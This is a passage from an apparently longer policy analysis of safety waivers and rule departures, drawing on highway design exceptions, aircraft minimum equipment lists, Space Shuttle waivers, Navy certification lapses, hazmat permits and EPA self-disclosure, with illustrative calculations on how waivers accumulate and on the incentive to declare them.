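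Neither warning sign is conclusive. The freeway result depends on only 14 exception sites that did not match their comparison group, and Porter and Wood recommend relying on the combined figure until someone collects more data. Four of their 30 estimates of the effect of exceptions looked significant, but one or two probably would by chance, and some of the four count the same crashes. *Safety Impacts of Design Exceptions on Nonfreeway Segments* (2013), a later journal article by Wood and Porter, reported no significant difference in crash frequency or severity on the other roads. The freeway result still deserves a larger study because freeways carry heavy traffic and a true increase of 39% would hurt many people.

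### Why the studies found so little

The Utah method would tend to hide local dangers. Porter and Wood usually knew which project had the exception, but not always the exact spot. When they knew the spot, they counted crashes for half a mile on either side. Otherwise, they counted crashes along the whole project. The average stretch was about five and a half miles, so a tight bend a few hundred feet long could be dangerous and still make little difference to the total. Their model also recorded only whether a road had an exception, so a shoulder six inches too narrow counted the same as a missing one.

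Some of the comparison roads may also have failed to meet the standards. The researchers could not always find construction plans, and aerial photographs do not show how steeply a bend is banked. An old road with an undeclared fault would have gone into the group without exceptions, making the two groups look more alike than they should.

Another possibility is that exceptions go to safer places. An engineer is more likely to request one, and a reviewer to approve it, where traffic is light and there have been few crashes. In several of the Kentucky requests, the applicant noted that the site had no history of crashes. Matching on traffic and layout removes only part of this bias. The same problem affects the factors in the crash calculation, and Porter and Wood warn that estimates from a broad sample of roads may mislead designers who apply them to exception sites.

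The review process may also have worked, with officials turning down the dangerous requests and insisting on good mitigation for the others. Porter and Wood take this view and call Utah's process "effective from a safety perspective". But they examined only exceptions that the state approved and built, so they couldn't tell whether the refused designs would have been worse.

Small departures from the criteria may not matter much. FHWA partly accepted this when it shortened its list of criteria, although the published evidence does not fully match its choices. In 2012, Porter and Wood searched four reference works for links between each criterion and crashes. They found links for all three of the criteria that FHWA later dropped, but none for four that it kept: stopping sight distance, cross slope, vertical clearance and structural capacity.

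Some of this has reasonable explanations. A published link may be too small to justify a formal procedure, and crash statistics for ordinary traffic are of little use in predicting whether a bridge will collapse under a heavy truck. Crash data offer less obvious support for keeping stopping sight distance. Hunter and colleagues report that a 1997 study found no sign that a change in how engineers calculate this distance had affected accident rates. They also report that a draft of the NCHRP review went further than FHWA did and recommended that a "performance-based" approach largely replace the criteria.

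The good record of design exceptions does not by itself justify dropping a criterion, because those exceptions went through review and many came with mitigation. Dropping the criterion would end that review, which may be what kept them safe. Porter and Wood say their findings do not support approving either more exceptions or fewer.

### Georgia's proposed monitoring

Hunter and colleagues designed a programme that would follow each exception in Georgia after construction. It would work in seven steps:

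1. Staff map every exception and the road around it, and record its type.
2. Each year they update the traffic and crash data.
3. They set aside sites with no crashes until the following year.
4. They flag a site if someone has died or suffered a serious injury there, if it had more crashes than a standard equation predicts, or if a larger share of its crashes now cause injuries.
5. For flagged sites, they look at the kinds of crash that this type of exception could cause, and test whether these have become more frequent or severe. A death or serious injury sends the site straight to the next step.
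6. An analyst reads the police reports to see whether the exception may have played a part.
7. If the effect exceeds a limit set by the state, a team carries out a road safety audit.

A site that stays below the thresholds for three years leaves the programme.

Hunter and colleagues tried the method on six sites with substandard bends or similar faults of alignment. Four had no recorded crashes in the study period. The fifth had fewer than the equation predicted. The sixth had more, but the kinds of crash that its alignment could have caused had not become more frequent or severe. None of the six needed an audit. Some crash records lacked coordinates and could not be matched to a site, so the first four sites may have had crashes that were not counted. Finding the right plans for a single site could take an hour. The researchers therefore want designers to put the exact coordinates of each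 exception on the request form, which would take almost no effort at that stage.

Chance is a serious problem when staff look at one site at a time. An ordinary road that expects four crashes a year will have five or more in about 37% of years, so the fourth step will flag many roads with nothing wrong with them. Real but modest increases are very hard to detect. If an exception raised the crash rate at such a site by 10%, an analyst would need about 160 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if they knew the normal rate exactly. The programme is therefore much better at finding a plainly dangerous site than at measuring a small added risk. It finds dangerous sites mainly because someone reads the reports after a bad crash.

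Pooling records from hundreds of sites would be more informative, and the researchers' database already covered 663. With enough sites, an analyst could begin to separate the possible reasons for the earlier results.

| Possible reason for finding no difference | What the pooled records would show if it is right |
|---|---|
| The earlier studies were too small or looked at too much road | A difference appears close to the exceptions, in the kinds of crash they could cause |
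| Exceptions go to safer places | The sites had fewer crashes than similar roads before construction as well |
| Mitigation works | Crashes rise where the agency added no safeguards, but not at similar sites where it did |
| The criterion matters little | The relevant crashes do not rise even where the shortfall is large and there is no mitigation |

The proposal would need additions to support all four comparisons. Its main database has fields for the type of exception and a link to the request, but none for the size of the shortfall or the mitigation, so an analyst would have to look these up file by file. It also leaves out refused requests. Tracking what the state built at those places would show whether reviewers had been turning down the more dangerous sites, though not how the rejected designs would have performed.

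## Who approves a waiver, how long it lasts and how waivers accumulate

A highway design exception usually lasts as long as the road does. Airlines also depart from their safety requirements when they fly a plane with a fault, but they generally have to repair the fault within days or months. NASA left waivers for the Space Shuttle open for much longer, and by 2003 it had thousands of them.

### Flying with broken equipment

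An airliner normally cannot take off unless all the equipment that affects its fitness to fly is working. The main exception is the minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of order and sets a time limit and conditions for each. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guide *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) gives the example of a plane with faulty de-icing equipment, which it does not need on a flight that will stay clear of ice.

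FAA specialists develop a master list for each type of aircraft, starting from the manufacturer's proposal. Each airline then writes its own list, which an FAA inspector must approve. The airline's list may be stricter than the master list but not more lenient.

Any item that affects airworthiness and is missing from the airline's list must work before the plane can fly. Wings, engines and landing gear never appear on the lists, so an airline can never defer their repair. This default is cautious, because leaving an item off by mistake can ground a plane that might have flown safely.

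Most items on the list have one of four repair categories. The airline does not count the day on which it records the fault.

| Category | Time allowed for repair | Deadline for a fault recorded on 26 January |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item, for example in days, flights or hours | Depends on the item |
| B | 3 calendar days | End of 29 January |
| C | 10 calendar days | End of 5 February |
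| D | 120 calendar days | End of 26 May, or 25 May in a leap year |

The conditions compensate for the faulty equipment. Mechanics may have to lock a faulty valve shut before the flight, or the crew may have to plan a different route because a satellite navigation unit is broken. The FAA wants conditions that people can check. For example, an airline can write that its distance-measuring equipment may be out of order if the flight stays below about 24,000 feet, but not that it may be out of order except "as required by" the regulations. A plane that breaks one of the conditions is not airworthy, even if the repair deadline has not passed.

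An airline's authorization also covers the conditions for extending a repair deadline once, and the FAA has separate provisions for further extensions. Extensions help when a spare part is late, but they can turn a short exception into a long one, as happened when the FAA departed from one of its own policies. According to an FAA notice, the agency found that people were misapplying its policy on relief for equipment installed after an aircraft's certification. It issued an interim departure from the policy in April 2018, and extensions kept the departure in force until November 2019.

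The FAA and the airline settle most of the safety questions before anything breaks. When a fault appears just before departure, the crew and mechanics check the minimum equipment list. If the item is not on the list, they cannot justify departing by arguing that the flight would probably be safe. The short repair deadlines are realistic because airlines can usually replace a broken part quickly. Setting a deadline is much harder when the fault is in the vehicle's design, as it often was at NASA.

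### Thousands of Shuttle waivers

The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, after insulating foam from the fuel tank struck it during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA tracked 5,396 hazards on its Critical Items List. For 4,222 of them, failure would destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these (77%), as it did whenever it could not redesign or replace the component.

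More than 36% of these waivers, at least 1,160, had gone ten years without a NASA review. Flights during that time could have confirmed or contradicted the original reasoning for a waiver, so a review was needed even though an old waiver may still be sound.

The reasoning behind waivers was often weak even when they were granted. The board quotes a 1988 review, done two years after the Shuttle Challenger was lost, that found NASA's waiver decisions subjective and its criteria inconsistent. The written justifications seemed biased towards proving that a design was safe, and some ignored significant evidence that it was not.

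Newspapers published quite different counts of Shuttle waivers. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) gave a total for all waivers and a smaller figure for critical systems. *Backstop* (Morring, 2005) gave the number for Discovery, the first Shuttle due to fly after the accident.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3,233 | Critical items with waivers in 2003 | Columbia Accident Investigation Board |
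| 1,672 | Waivers for accepted flaws in critical systems when Columbia last flew, twice the number at the time of the Challenger accident | Kelly |
| About 6,000 | Waivers of every kind when Columbia last flew | Kelly |
| About 500 | Waivers of every kind in June 2005 | Kelly |
| About 300 | Waivers on Discovery in April 2005 | Morring |

The two figures for critical systems differ partly because the board counted components and the newspaper counted waivers. One waiver may have covered several components, and the newspaper may have used a narrower definition of "critical". The figure of 300 is for one vehicle and the figure of 500 is for the whole programme.

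The total number of waivers fell by about 90% between the accident and June 2005, but not all of this drop came from repairs. Kelly reports that reviewers found thousands of waivers for parts that no longer flew, systems that NASA had since redesigned, or procedures it no longer used. One type of problem could also produce hundreds of separate waivers. According to SpaceNews, NASA discarded hundreds more because the requirement behind them was impractical. One requirement from the 1970s called for a waiver for every piece of flight hardware that emitted electromagnetic interference, which even a wristwatch does.

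Most of the reduction probably came from paperwork rather than repairs, though none of these accounts gives the exact split. Removing an obsolete waiver makes it easier for managers to find the waivers that matter, but does not by itself make a Shuttle safer. A team that reviewed the programme in 1999 had warned that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, made the accepted risks "invisible" to managers deciding whether to launch.

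Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, partly defended the large total in a 2005 memo, arguing that NASA had more waivers than other organisations because its requirements were stricter. An example in SpaceNews supports his argument. An engineer wiped a blemish off a seal before asking the hardware's designers, so the procedure technically needed a waiver. An organisation with looser rules would have had nothing to record. A high count can therefore result from strict requirements or careful reporting as well as from danger.

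But Hale admitted that the old process had serious faults. Managers had granted too many waivers for the life of the programme, with no plan to meet the requirement again. Some had accepted unmeasured risks solely because of the schedule. Hale now wanted managers to ask first whether they could bring the hardware back into compliance. If they could not, they needed technical evidence that the hardware would be safe for at least a limited time. He also wanted a plan for retiring every remaining waiver.

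### Forty new waivers a year

Once a waiver system has run for long enough to settle down, a simple formula gives the number of open waivers:

open waivers = waivers granted per year × average life in years

An authority that grants 40 waivers a year will eventually have 800 open at once if each lasts 20 years, but only 80 if each lasts two years. Counting only approvals would not show this difference. With 20-year waivers, the authority would have only 400 open after ten years, and the managers who approved the early ones may have left before the total becomes a problem.

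The average life of a waiver has to include renewals. If waivers expire after two years but officials renew 90% of them each time, the average waiver runs for ten terms, or 20 years, and the authority is back to 800 waivers in force. It also has to make 400 renewal decisions a year, ten times the number of new waivers it grants. Officials with that workload may begin renewing waivers without reading them, which would keep the renewal rate high. If they renewed only half, the average life would fall to four years and the number in force to 160.

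Expiry dates reduce the number of waivers in force only if many waivers are not renewed. It helps if renewal requires new evidence, such as the results of inspections since the last approval. It also helps if a waiver lapses by default, because the applicant then has to act to keep it.

### Expired certificates in Japan

The US Navy kept ships at sea after their crews' training certifications had expired. Crews must renew these certifications, which cover areas such as seamanship and air warfare. In June 2017, 37% of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. This was more than five times the share in GAO's May 2015 report.

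GAO's 37% figure is the share of certifications that had expired, although the broadcaster VOA reported it as the share of ships with expired certifications. The share of ships was higher. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 cruisers and destroyers had expired certifications for seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare. Navy Times' *New evidence of dismal readiness among Navy's Japan-based ships* (2017) reports that more than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months.

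The ships kept sailing under risk assessment plans known as RAMPs, which allowed the local destroyer squadron, the fleet's trainers and commanders in the United States to keep a ship on patrol even though its crew's qualifications had lapsed in areas as basic as navigation and damage control. Such a plan is in effect a waiver. It can list tasks that an untrained crew should avoid, but the crew still lacks the training.

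The crews had little chance to catch up on training. According to Fox News' *Report maintenance of overseas ported ships growing problem for Navy*, the Navy expected cruisers and destroyers based in the United States to spend about 60% of their time on training and maintenance, while those based in Japan would spend 33% on maintenance and had no time set aside for training. The number of ships based overseas had doubled since 2006 as military commanders asked for more of them. In 2015 GAO warned that the Navy had neither a sustainable schedule for these ships nor a full assessment of the risks. CNN reports that the Navy had planned to add training time but had not put the new schedule into effect by September 2017.

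In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. In August the USS John S. McCain, also based in Japan, collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten died. GAO's figures don't prove that lapsed training caused either collision. Eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications, so an accident in the group would probably have involved one of those eight even if training had played no part. Crews also had other problems, including reduced numbers and workweeks of more than 100 hours for some sailors.

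The figures show that the expiry dates had stopped working as limits. An airline may not fly a plane once its repair deadline passes, but commanders in Japan could send out a ship whose crew's certification had expired if they wrote a plan (a RAMP). They were also under pressure to provide ships for patrol. After these failures became known, Admiral Scott Swift took direct charge of the RAMPs. This moved the decision to a higher rank but created no time for training.

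### Approval by people without a launch date

Shortly before Columbia's last flight, tests showed that several of the rings used to attach the booster rockets to the fuel tank were well below the required strength. The rings were supposed to withstand 1.4 times the greatest load NASA expected. An official lowered the requirement to 1.25 times that load after a cursory briefing and without a full technical review. The board concluded that the purpose was to keep to the launch schedule. The rings did not cause the accident, but the decision had reduced their safety margin.

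NASA's structure made it easy to waive technical requirements. The Shuttle programme controlled the requirements and the waivers to them, as well as its own costs and schedule. Safety staff depended on the programme for money. One safety official held four roles across the programme, the Johnson Space Center and NASA headquarters, and was supposed to assess his own work independently.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board modelled it partly on SUBSAFE, a programme that the Navy began two months after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963. The managers of a submarine project can alter a SUBSAFE requirement only if the organisation responsible for technical requirements and another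 that verifies compliance both agree. When the programme began, the Navy limited how deep a submarine could dive until independent reviewers had recertified it, which gave its crew some protection while the work was unfinished.

According to the board, SUBSAFE grants few waivers, partly because its requirements are clear and achievable. The Navy's nuclear reactor programme also records the reasons for every technical requirement, so someone who receives a waiver request years later can find out what the requirement was meant to prevent.

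The board's evidence that independence improves safety is suggestive at best. The board reports that rockets the independent Aerospace Corporation checked for the US Air Force had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the Air Force may have used different rockets, carried different payloads and spent more on each launch, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of independent checking.

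NASA followed the recommendation in January 2005, when it set up the independent technical authority under its chief engineer, Rex Geveden. He told SpaceNews that the Shuttle programme had owned its requirements and judged its own compliance with them. An outside panel could consider waivers without pressure from costs and schedules.

NASA later divided this authority among engineering, safety and medical officials, many of them at its field centres. A waiver at its Armstrong centre, for example, has separate engineering and safety signatures. Local officials know the equipment better than headquarters would, but they also work more closely with the people who want the waiver, which may make them less independent. The US government's rules for its own AI systems also raise a problem of independence, because the officials who grant waivers also have the job of promoting AI.

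A separate approving authority solves only part of the problem. It still relies on the programme's engineers to report shortfalls and supply the analysis. An authority with no responsibility for the schedule may also refuse waivers too readily. And if it inherits 6,000 waivers and has a small staff, it may sign renewals as quickly as the programme did.

### How small risks add up

Whoever approves waivers usually considers them one at a time, and a risk that looks negligible in one request can be serious when hundreds are open. Suppose a spacecraft flies with 300 waivers, and each adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing the vehicle on a flight. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them destroys the vehicle is:

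1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^300 ≈ 3%

An official could reasonably approve any one of these waivers, but together they would destroy about one vehicle in every 34 flights. A spacecraft would have roughly a 26% chance of being lost within ten flights. If the engineers consistently underestimated the risk and the true risk from each waiver was 3 in 10,000, the added risk per flight would be about 9%.

The numbers are invented and don't describe the Shuttle. If each of the 3,233 waived critical items had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Shuttle on a given flight, more than a quarter of all flights would have been lost. NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, so most of those items must have been much safer, but it was difficult to find the ones that weren't.

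Waivers are often not independent, which can make the total too high or too low. If all 300 waivers describe the same weak seal, they add only one risk of 1 in 10,000, and the calculation overstates the danger by a factor of 300. Kelly reported that one type of problem could produce hundreds of waivers, which suggests that the Shuttle's records contained some such repetition.

A later waiver can invalidate the risk estimate behind an earlier one. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail on one flight in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail on one flight in 10,000, and an engineer uses this figure to justify a waiver for the main pump. Years later, another office approves a waiver for a cheaper backup that fails on one flight in ten. Both pumps will now fail on one flight in 1,000, which is ten times the risk stated in the first waiver, but nobody has updated that waiver.

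A common cause of failure can do even more harm. If cold weather stops both the main pump and its backup on one flight in 100, the chance of losing both is at least 1 in 100.

Someone has to examine open waivers together, because one can undermine another. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, requires an aircraft's master equipment list to deal with several items being out of order at once. Before the Columbia accident, by contrast, NASA stopped requiring Boeing, which analysed the Shuttle's hazards, to consider the vehicle as a whole. From 2001 Boeing examined each subsystem separately, so it could easily miss conflicts between waivers in different subsystems.

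### Normalization of deviance

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how NASA came to accept a growing risk before the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the joints of the booster rockets, but engineers found after several flights that gas had damaged them. Engineers at NASA and its contractor repeatedly reported unexpected damage, analysed it and decided that the remaining margin made the risk acceptable, and the next Shuttle returned safely. When they later found worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted, although the original design allowed for no damage.

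Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance, a term that people have since applied to many other organisations, including AI companies. In her account, managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, believed they were doing careful engineering and did not knowingly break the rules. Formal waivers were part of the process. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA had placed a launch constraint in 1985 because of the seals, and that the manager of the booster project then waived it for one flight after another. Challenger's last launch took place on an unusually cold morning. A joint failed, and all seven people aboard died.

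The Columbia board saw a similar pattern in NASA's response to foam. Over 22 years, managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. At the review for the next flight, managers repeated earlier assessments of foam loss and approved the launch. That flight succeeded, and the review for Columbia did not discuss the strike. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the mission's management team looked up the reasoning behind the earlier approval and called it "lousy".

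A safe return was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Before Challenger, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. By the rule of three from the robotaxi example, that record cannot rule out a risk of about 12% per flight. Each success may also have made the next approval easier, although it gave little evidence about whether the seals would work in colder weather.

The main objection to Vaughan's idea is that hindsight can make almost any decision look deviant. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated how predictable the outcome had been. Accident investigators know which part failed, so they trace its history and easily find the meetings at which someone accepted a risk. They rarely examine the parts that never failed but whose risks NASA accepted in the same way. On Columbia's last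 flight, 77% of the most critical items had waivers. If one of the most critical items had failed at random, investigators would probably have found that it had a waiver, even if waivers had no connection with failure.

Vaughan tried to reconstruct what the engineers knew at the time, partly to guard against hindsight, but her main case is still one that ended in disaster. Engineers often learn from experience that a requirement was too strict, and relaxing it is then a sensible correction. From inside an organisation, such a correction can look much like normalization of deviance.

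Warnings given before an accident are better evidence than findings made afterwards, because hindsight cannot have influenced them. The team that reviewed the Shuttle programme in 1999 found that the programme was using past success to justify accepting more risk. Two years before the collisions, GAO described the lack of training time in Japan. But many organisations receive such warnings and never have an accident, so a fair test would have to count those cases too.

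An approving authority can reduce the problem by stating in each waiver what result would end it. For the O-rings, this could have been damage beyond a maximum depth set before the next flight. If engineers had then found such damage, the waiver would have ended even though the Shuttle had landed safely.

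## Records, audits and the incentive to declare a departure

A waiver that ends when damage exceeds a set depth protects people only if someone keeps a good record of the limit and a good auditor later measures the damage. Records and audits don't help much with undeclared departures, and companies often have financial reasons not to declare them.

### What goes in the record

A usable record has at least eight fields. The table fills them in for the old bridge with the narrow shoulder, using invented details.

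| Field | Entry for the bridge | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The manual's eight-foot shoulder, with the edition and page | Nobody can tell which rule the waiver covers |
| Extent of the shortfall | Five feet instead of eight, for the 200 feet of the bridge | The agency narrows the approach road too and claims the same permission |
| Reason | Widening the bridge would cost more than the rest of the job | The waiver continues after the reason for it has gone |
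| Added risk | About one extra crash every ten years | Nobody can compare the prediction with the crash record or add up the risks of several waivers |
| Compensating measure | A warning sign at each end, which the local depot inspects every spring | A sign falls down and nobody replaces it |
| Approver | The chief engineer's name and the date | Someone without the authority approves it, and nobody answers for the decision |
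| End date | The next reconstruction, or sooner if there are two shoulder crashes in a year | The waiver becomes permanent by default |
| Closure evidence | Measurements and photographs of the widened shoulder | Staff close the file while the shoulder is still narrow |

An entry that could apply to almost any bridge, such as "widening is not practicable", is harder to spot than a blank field. Most of the explanations that British companies gave for departing from their governance code were similarly general.

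### Permits for dangerous cargo

The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) regulates the transport of explosives, poisons and other dangerous goods. It can issue a special permit that lets a company depart from the regulations if the company's alternative is at least as safe. It also grants "approvals", another form of relief. Occupational Health & Safety's *Problems Remain in PHMSA's Hazmat Permits Oversight* (2009) reported about 5,500 permit holders and 118,000 approvals.

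PHMSA is part of the Department of Transportation (DOT), whose inspector general audits the department's programmes. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *New Approaches Needed in Managing PHMSA's Special Permits and Approvals Program* (2010) examines in detail 99 permits and 56 approvals from a statistical sample of applications from 2004 to 2008. PHMSA had not considered the applicant's record of accidents and violations in any of these cases, and one company had received an approval despite 178 incidents and 23 violations.

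For 65% of the permits and all the approvals, PHMSA's review was incomplete, lacked evidence of equal safety or did not exist. For 90% of the new permits and the permits that companies had joined as additional parties, PHMSA did not consult other transport agencies, which might have held useful safety data on the applicants. It consulted them on none of the renewals.

The end dates achieved little. A renewal lasts four years at most, but PHMSA refused only one of the 39 renewal requests in the sample, and its renewal files relied on evaluations that could be several years old. Of the renewed and joined permits, 60% were more than ten years old and a third were more than 20. The auditors wanted PHMSA to consider writing the older permits into the regulations, much as ACUS advises for waivers that an agency keeps granting.

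The auditors also made unannounced visits to 27 companies and found that more than half were breaking the terms of their permits. They had chosen high-risk companies, so the proportion among all permit holders may have been lower. Some managers did not know which permits applied to their site, and some did not know they had a permit. The confusion may have arisen partly because PHMSA had issued permits to trade associations, in effect covering thousands of member companies without checking their safety or their need for a permit.

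The audit examined PHMSA's procedures and did not compare accident rates with and without permits, so it does not prove that the permits caused accidents. But PHMSA could not have shown that the permits were safe either. The Department of Transportation (2010) told Congress that it had inherited a programme suffering from "almost a decade of neglect". PHMSA agreed to check applicants' histories, document equivalence and stop issuing permits to associations. HSToday reports that a later audit found its checks on applicants improving, with most first-tier reviews finished within 120 days, though faster reviews do not show whether permit holders now obey the terms.

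### What an auditor can check

An auditor can check whether records are complete by looking for empty fields in a sample of files. Checking whether the reasons hold requires evidence from outside the file, such as a builder's quotation for widening the bridge or a fresh run of the crash calculation. The auditor must visit the site, preferably unannounced, to confirm that a compensating measure exists. Reading PHMSA's files alone would not have revealed that some managers had never heard of their own permits.

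These checks all start from the register of approved waivers, so they cannot find a narrow shoulder that nobody declared. Financial auditors have the same problem with missing entries in company accounts. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, explains that sampling the recorded items cannot reveal the omitted ones. An auditor who suspects that a company has unrecorded debts should therefore check which debts its later payments settled. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor can start from shipping documents.

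A highway agency might have 1,000 bridges, 100 of them with narrow shoulders, and list only 60 of those 100 in its register. An auditor could read all 60 files, find them in order and learn nothing about the other 40. An auditor who instead measured 50 bridges picked at random from all 1,000 would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one undeclared case.

The estimate would be rough. Two undeclared cases in a sample of 50 would suggest 40 across the network, but the true number could plausibly be from about 5 to 140. If the auditor found none, there could still be up to about 60, by the rule of three. The auditor could narrow the range by measuring more bridges or by concentrating on older ones, where narrow shoulders are more likely.

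The auditor should take the list from people who had no reason to hide the departure. For bridges, the list could be the maintenance department's inventory. For software, the auditor can run a checking tool on the whole program and compare the violations it finds with the approved deviations. To catch reclassification, the auditor must also sample the jobs that the agency called resurfacing and check whether they were really reconstructions.

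### The cheapest way around a rule

A company might have to spend 100, an illustrative figure, to meet a requirement. It could instead get a waiver, reclassify the activity, or break the rule and tell nobody.

| Option | Certain cost | Expected penalty | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 100 | None | 100 |
| Get a waiver | 30 | None | 30 |
| Reclassify | 5 | 10% chance of 100 | 15 |
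| Silent breach | 0 | 20% chance of 200 | 40 |

The waiver costs 30 because the company has to analyse the risk, pay for a compensating measure and wait for an answer. A company that cares only about cost will reclassify, for 15. Improving the waiver procedure would make no difference to this company unless it also halved the price. (US government agencies have a similar way out when they decide whether an AI system belongs in the category with the strictest rules.)

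If inspectors detected half of all improper reclassifications instead of a tenth, reclassifying would cost 5 + 50 = 55, and the waiver would be the cheapest option at 30. The two options cost the same when inspectors detect 25%.

Suppose the regulator, worried about weak waivers, demands much more evidence, which doubles the cost of a waiver to 60. Reclassification still costs 55, but a silent breach costs 40 and is now the cheapest choice. The regulator would receive fewer applications and might conclude that companies were complying more. To make the 60-unit waiver the cheapest again, inspectors would have to detect more than 30% of silent breaches and more than 55% of improper reclassifications. A regulator that makes its waiver process stricter therefore also needs to check for silent breaches and improper reclassifications.

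A risk of refusal has a similar effect. The original waiver costs 30 only if the company is sure to get it. If one application in four fails and the company then has to comply, the expected cost rises to 30 + 25 = 55. A refused applicant would also be foolish to break the rule silently because, unlike a company that never applied, it has told the regulator where to look.

Real companies do not decide on expected cost alone. Some managers obey the law without doing the calculation, and others would pay well over 40 to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing 200. An accident at an undeclared site could also cost far more than the official penalty. The table leaves out harm to other people, who may be worst off under the option that is cheapest for the company.

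### Making it worthwhile to report

Economists have studied a similar choice. In the model of Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, people who have done something harmful can report it and pay a fixed sanction *r*. If they keep quiet, an inspector examines them with probability *p*, and they then pay a larger sanction *s*. Someone who cares only about the expected cost will report if:

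*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

For the silent breach in the example, *p* × *s* is 20% of 200, or 40. The company will therefore declare its departure if doing so costs no more than 40 and it has no cheaper alternative.

Kaplow and Shavell show that the best sanction for people who report their own violations is exactly *p* × *s*, the probability of being caught multiplied by the sanction for those caught. Violators then pay the same on average as they would have without self-reporting, so the law deters them just as much. The authority saves money because it no longer has to inspect those who have reported. If 300 out of 1,000 companies break a rule, an authority that inspects 20% of all companies makes 200 inspections. Once the 300 report themselves, it can inspect 20% of the remaining 700, which takes only 140 inspections. Reporting also replaces an uncertain sanction with a certain one, which benefits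 people who dislike risk.

Setting the cost of reporting too low weakens the rule. If declaring a departure costs 30 and hiding it costs 40, a company that would gain 35 by departing will depart and declare it, although it would have complied if its only other option had been to hide the departure. A waiver authority has some protection against this because it can refuse a bad request, whereas nobody can refuse a report in a comply-or-explain system or in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

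Self-reporting also cannot replace inspections. If nobody could detect a breach, *p* × *s* is zero, and a company that cares only about cost will not pay anything to declare it.

### Confessions to the EPA

Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced or eliminated the penalty for a facility that finds its own violation, reports it in writing within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60. The facility must also take steps to prevent a recurrence. The policy does not cover repeated violations or those that caused serious harm. Unlike a waiver, it does not permit the facility to continue the departure.

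Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations this way from 1997 to 2003. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) examined whether facilities that reported themselves later had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks. They matched each disclosing facility with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed violations. The analysis of releases included only the facilities in the sample that had to report their toxic emissions.

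Facilities that disclosed afterwards had about 20% fewer accidental releases per year than the matched facilities, a drop of about 0.35 from an earlier average of 1.7 across the sample. Regulators also inspected the disclosing facilities 17% less often.

The benefit seems to have come mainly from facilities that already had clean records. Their releases fell by 23%, and so did their inspections. Among facilities with recent violations, releases fell by 7%, which could easily have been chance, and there was no sign that regulators inspected them less. Toffel and Short conclude that disclosure is a useful signal only if the regulator also considers the facility's history, which PHMSA had failed to do with its permit applicants.

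The matching is careful, but it cannot show that disclosure caused the improvement. A new manager who had decided to clean up a plant might both report old violations and replace the leaking tanks. Facilities also report their own releases, so those that expected fewer inspections may have reported less thoroughly. The difference in releases between the two groups was only marginally significant. The abstract of the published version, by Toffel and Short (2011), reports better compliance and environmental performance among disclosing firms without separating them by past record.

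Companies may also disclose mainly minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared self-reported violations with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported ones were typically minor and more often involved a failure to report something. This is partly because the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. Still, judging these companies by what they disclosed would give too favourable a picture.

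Studies disagree about whether inspections encourage companies to disclose their own violations, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts they do. *Turning Themselves In* found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action, or if an EPA initiative had narrowly targeted them. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence of such an effect when it compared 551 companies that disclosed violations with 551 that regulators had caught. But regulators presumably caught many of the second group through inspections, so this comparison could easily hide the effect of inspections. The first result is therefore more persuasive.

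### Who should see the register

A register can be open to everyone, to the regulator alone, or only to the organisation that keeps it.

| Register | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Neighbours and workers can check whether the safeguards exist, and competitors can object to favouritism | Applicants may write guardedly, and the entries may help someone who wants to cause harm |
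| Regulator only | Companies can be frank, and the regulator can compare records across an industry | Outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator approves too much |
| Internal | Staff can record small departures quickly | The organisation can lose, alter or ignore its own records |

PolicyRisk's *DOT Greenlights Some Hazardous Hauls, Denies Others* (2025) covers a public notice of the special permits the DOT had granted and denied. Toffel and Short, however, had to file freedom of information requests to get the EPA's records of self-reported violations. MISRA's deviation records are normally shared only between the supplier and the customer.

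The case for publication is that people are less likely to submit a weak request if their neighbours and competitors will read it. Published refusals also show later applicants what will be refused. Secrecy can leave people unaware of a danger near their homes. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Is EPA's Get Out of Jail Free Program Working* asks whether it is acceptable for the Audit Policy to shield information about potentially serious pollution. But published reasons can still be poor, as the British companies' explanations show.

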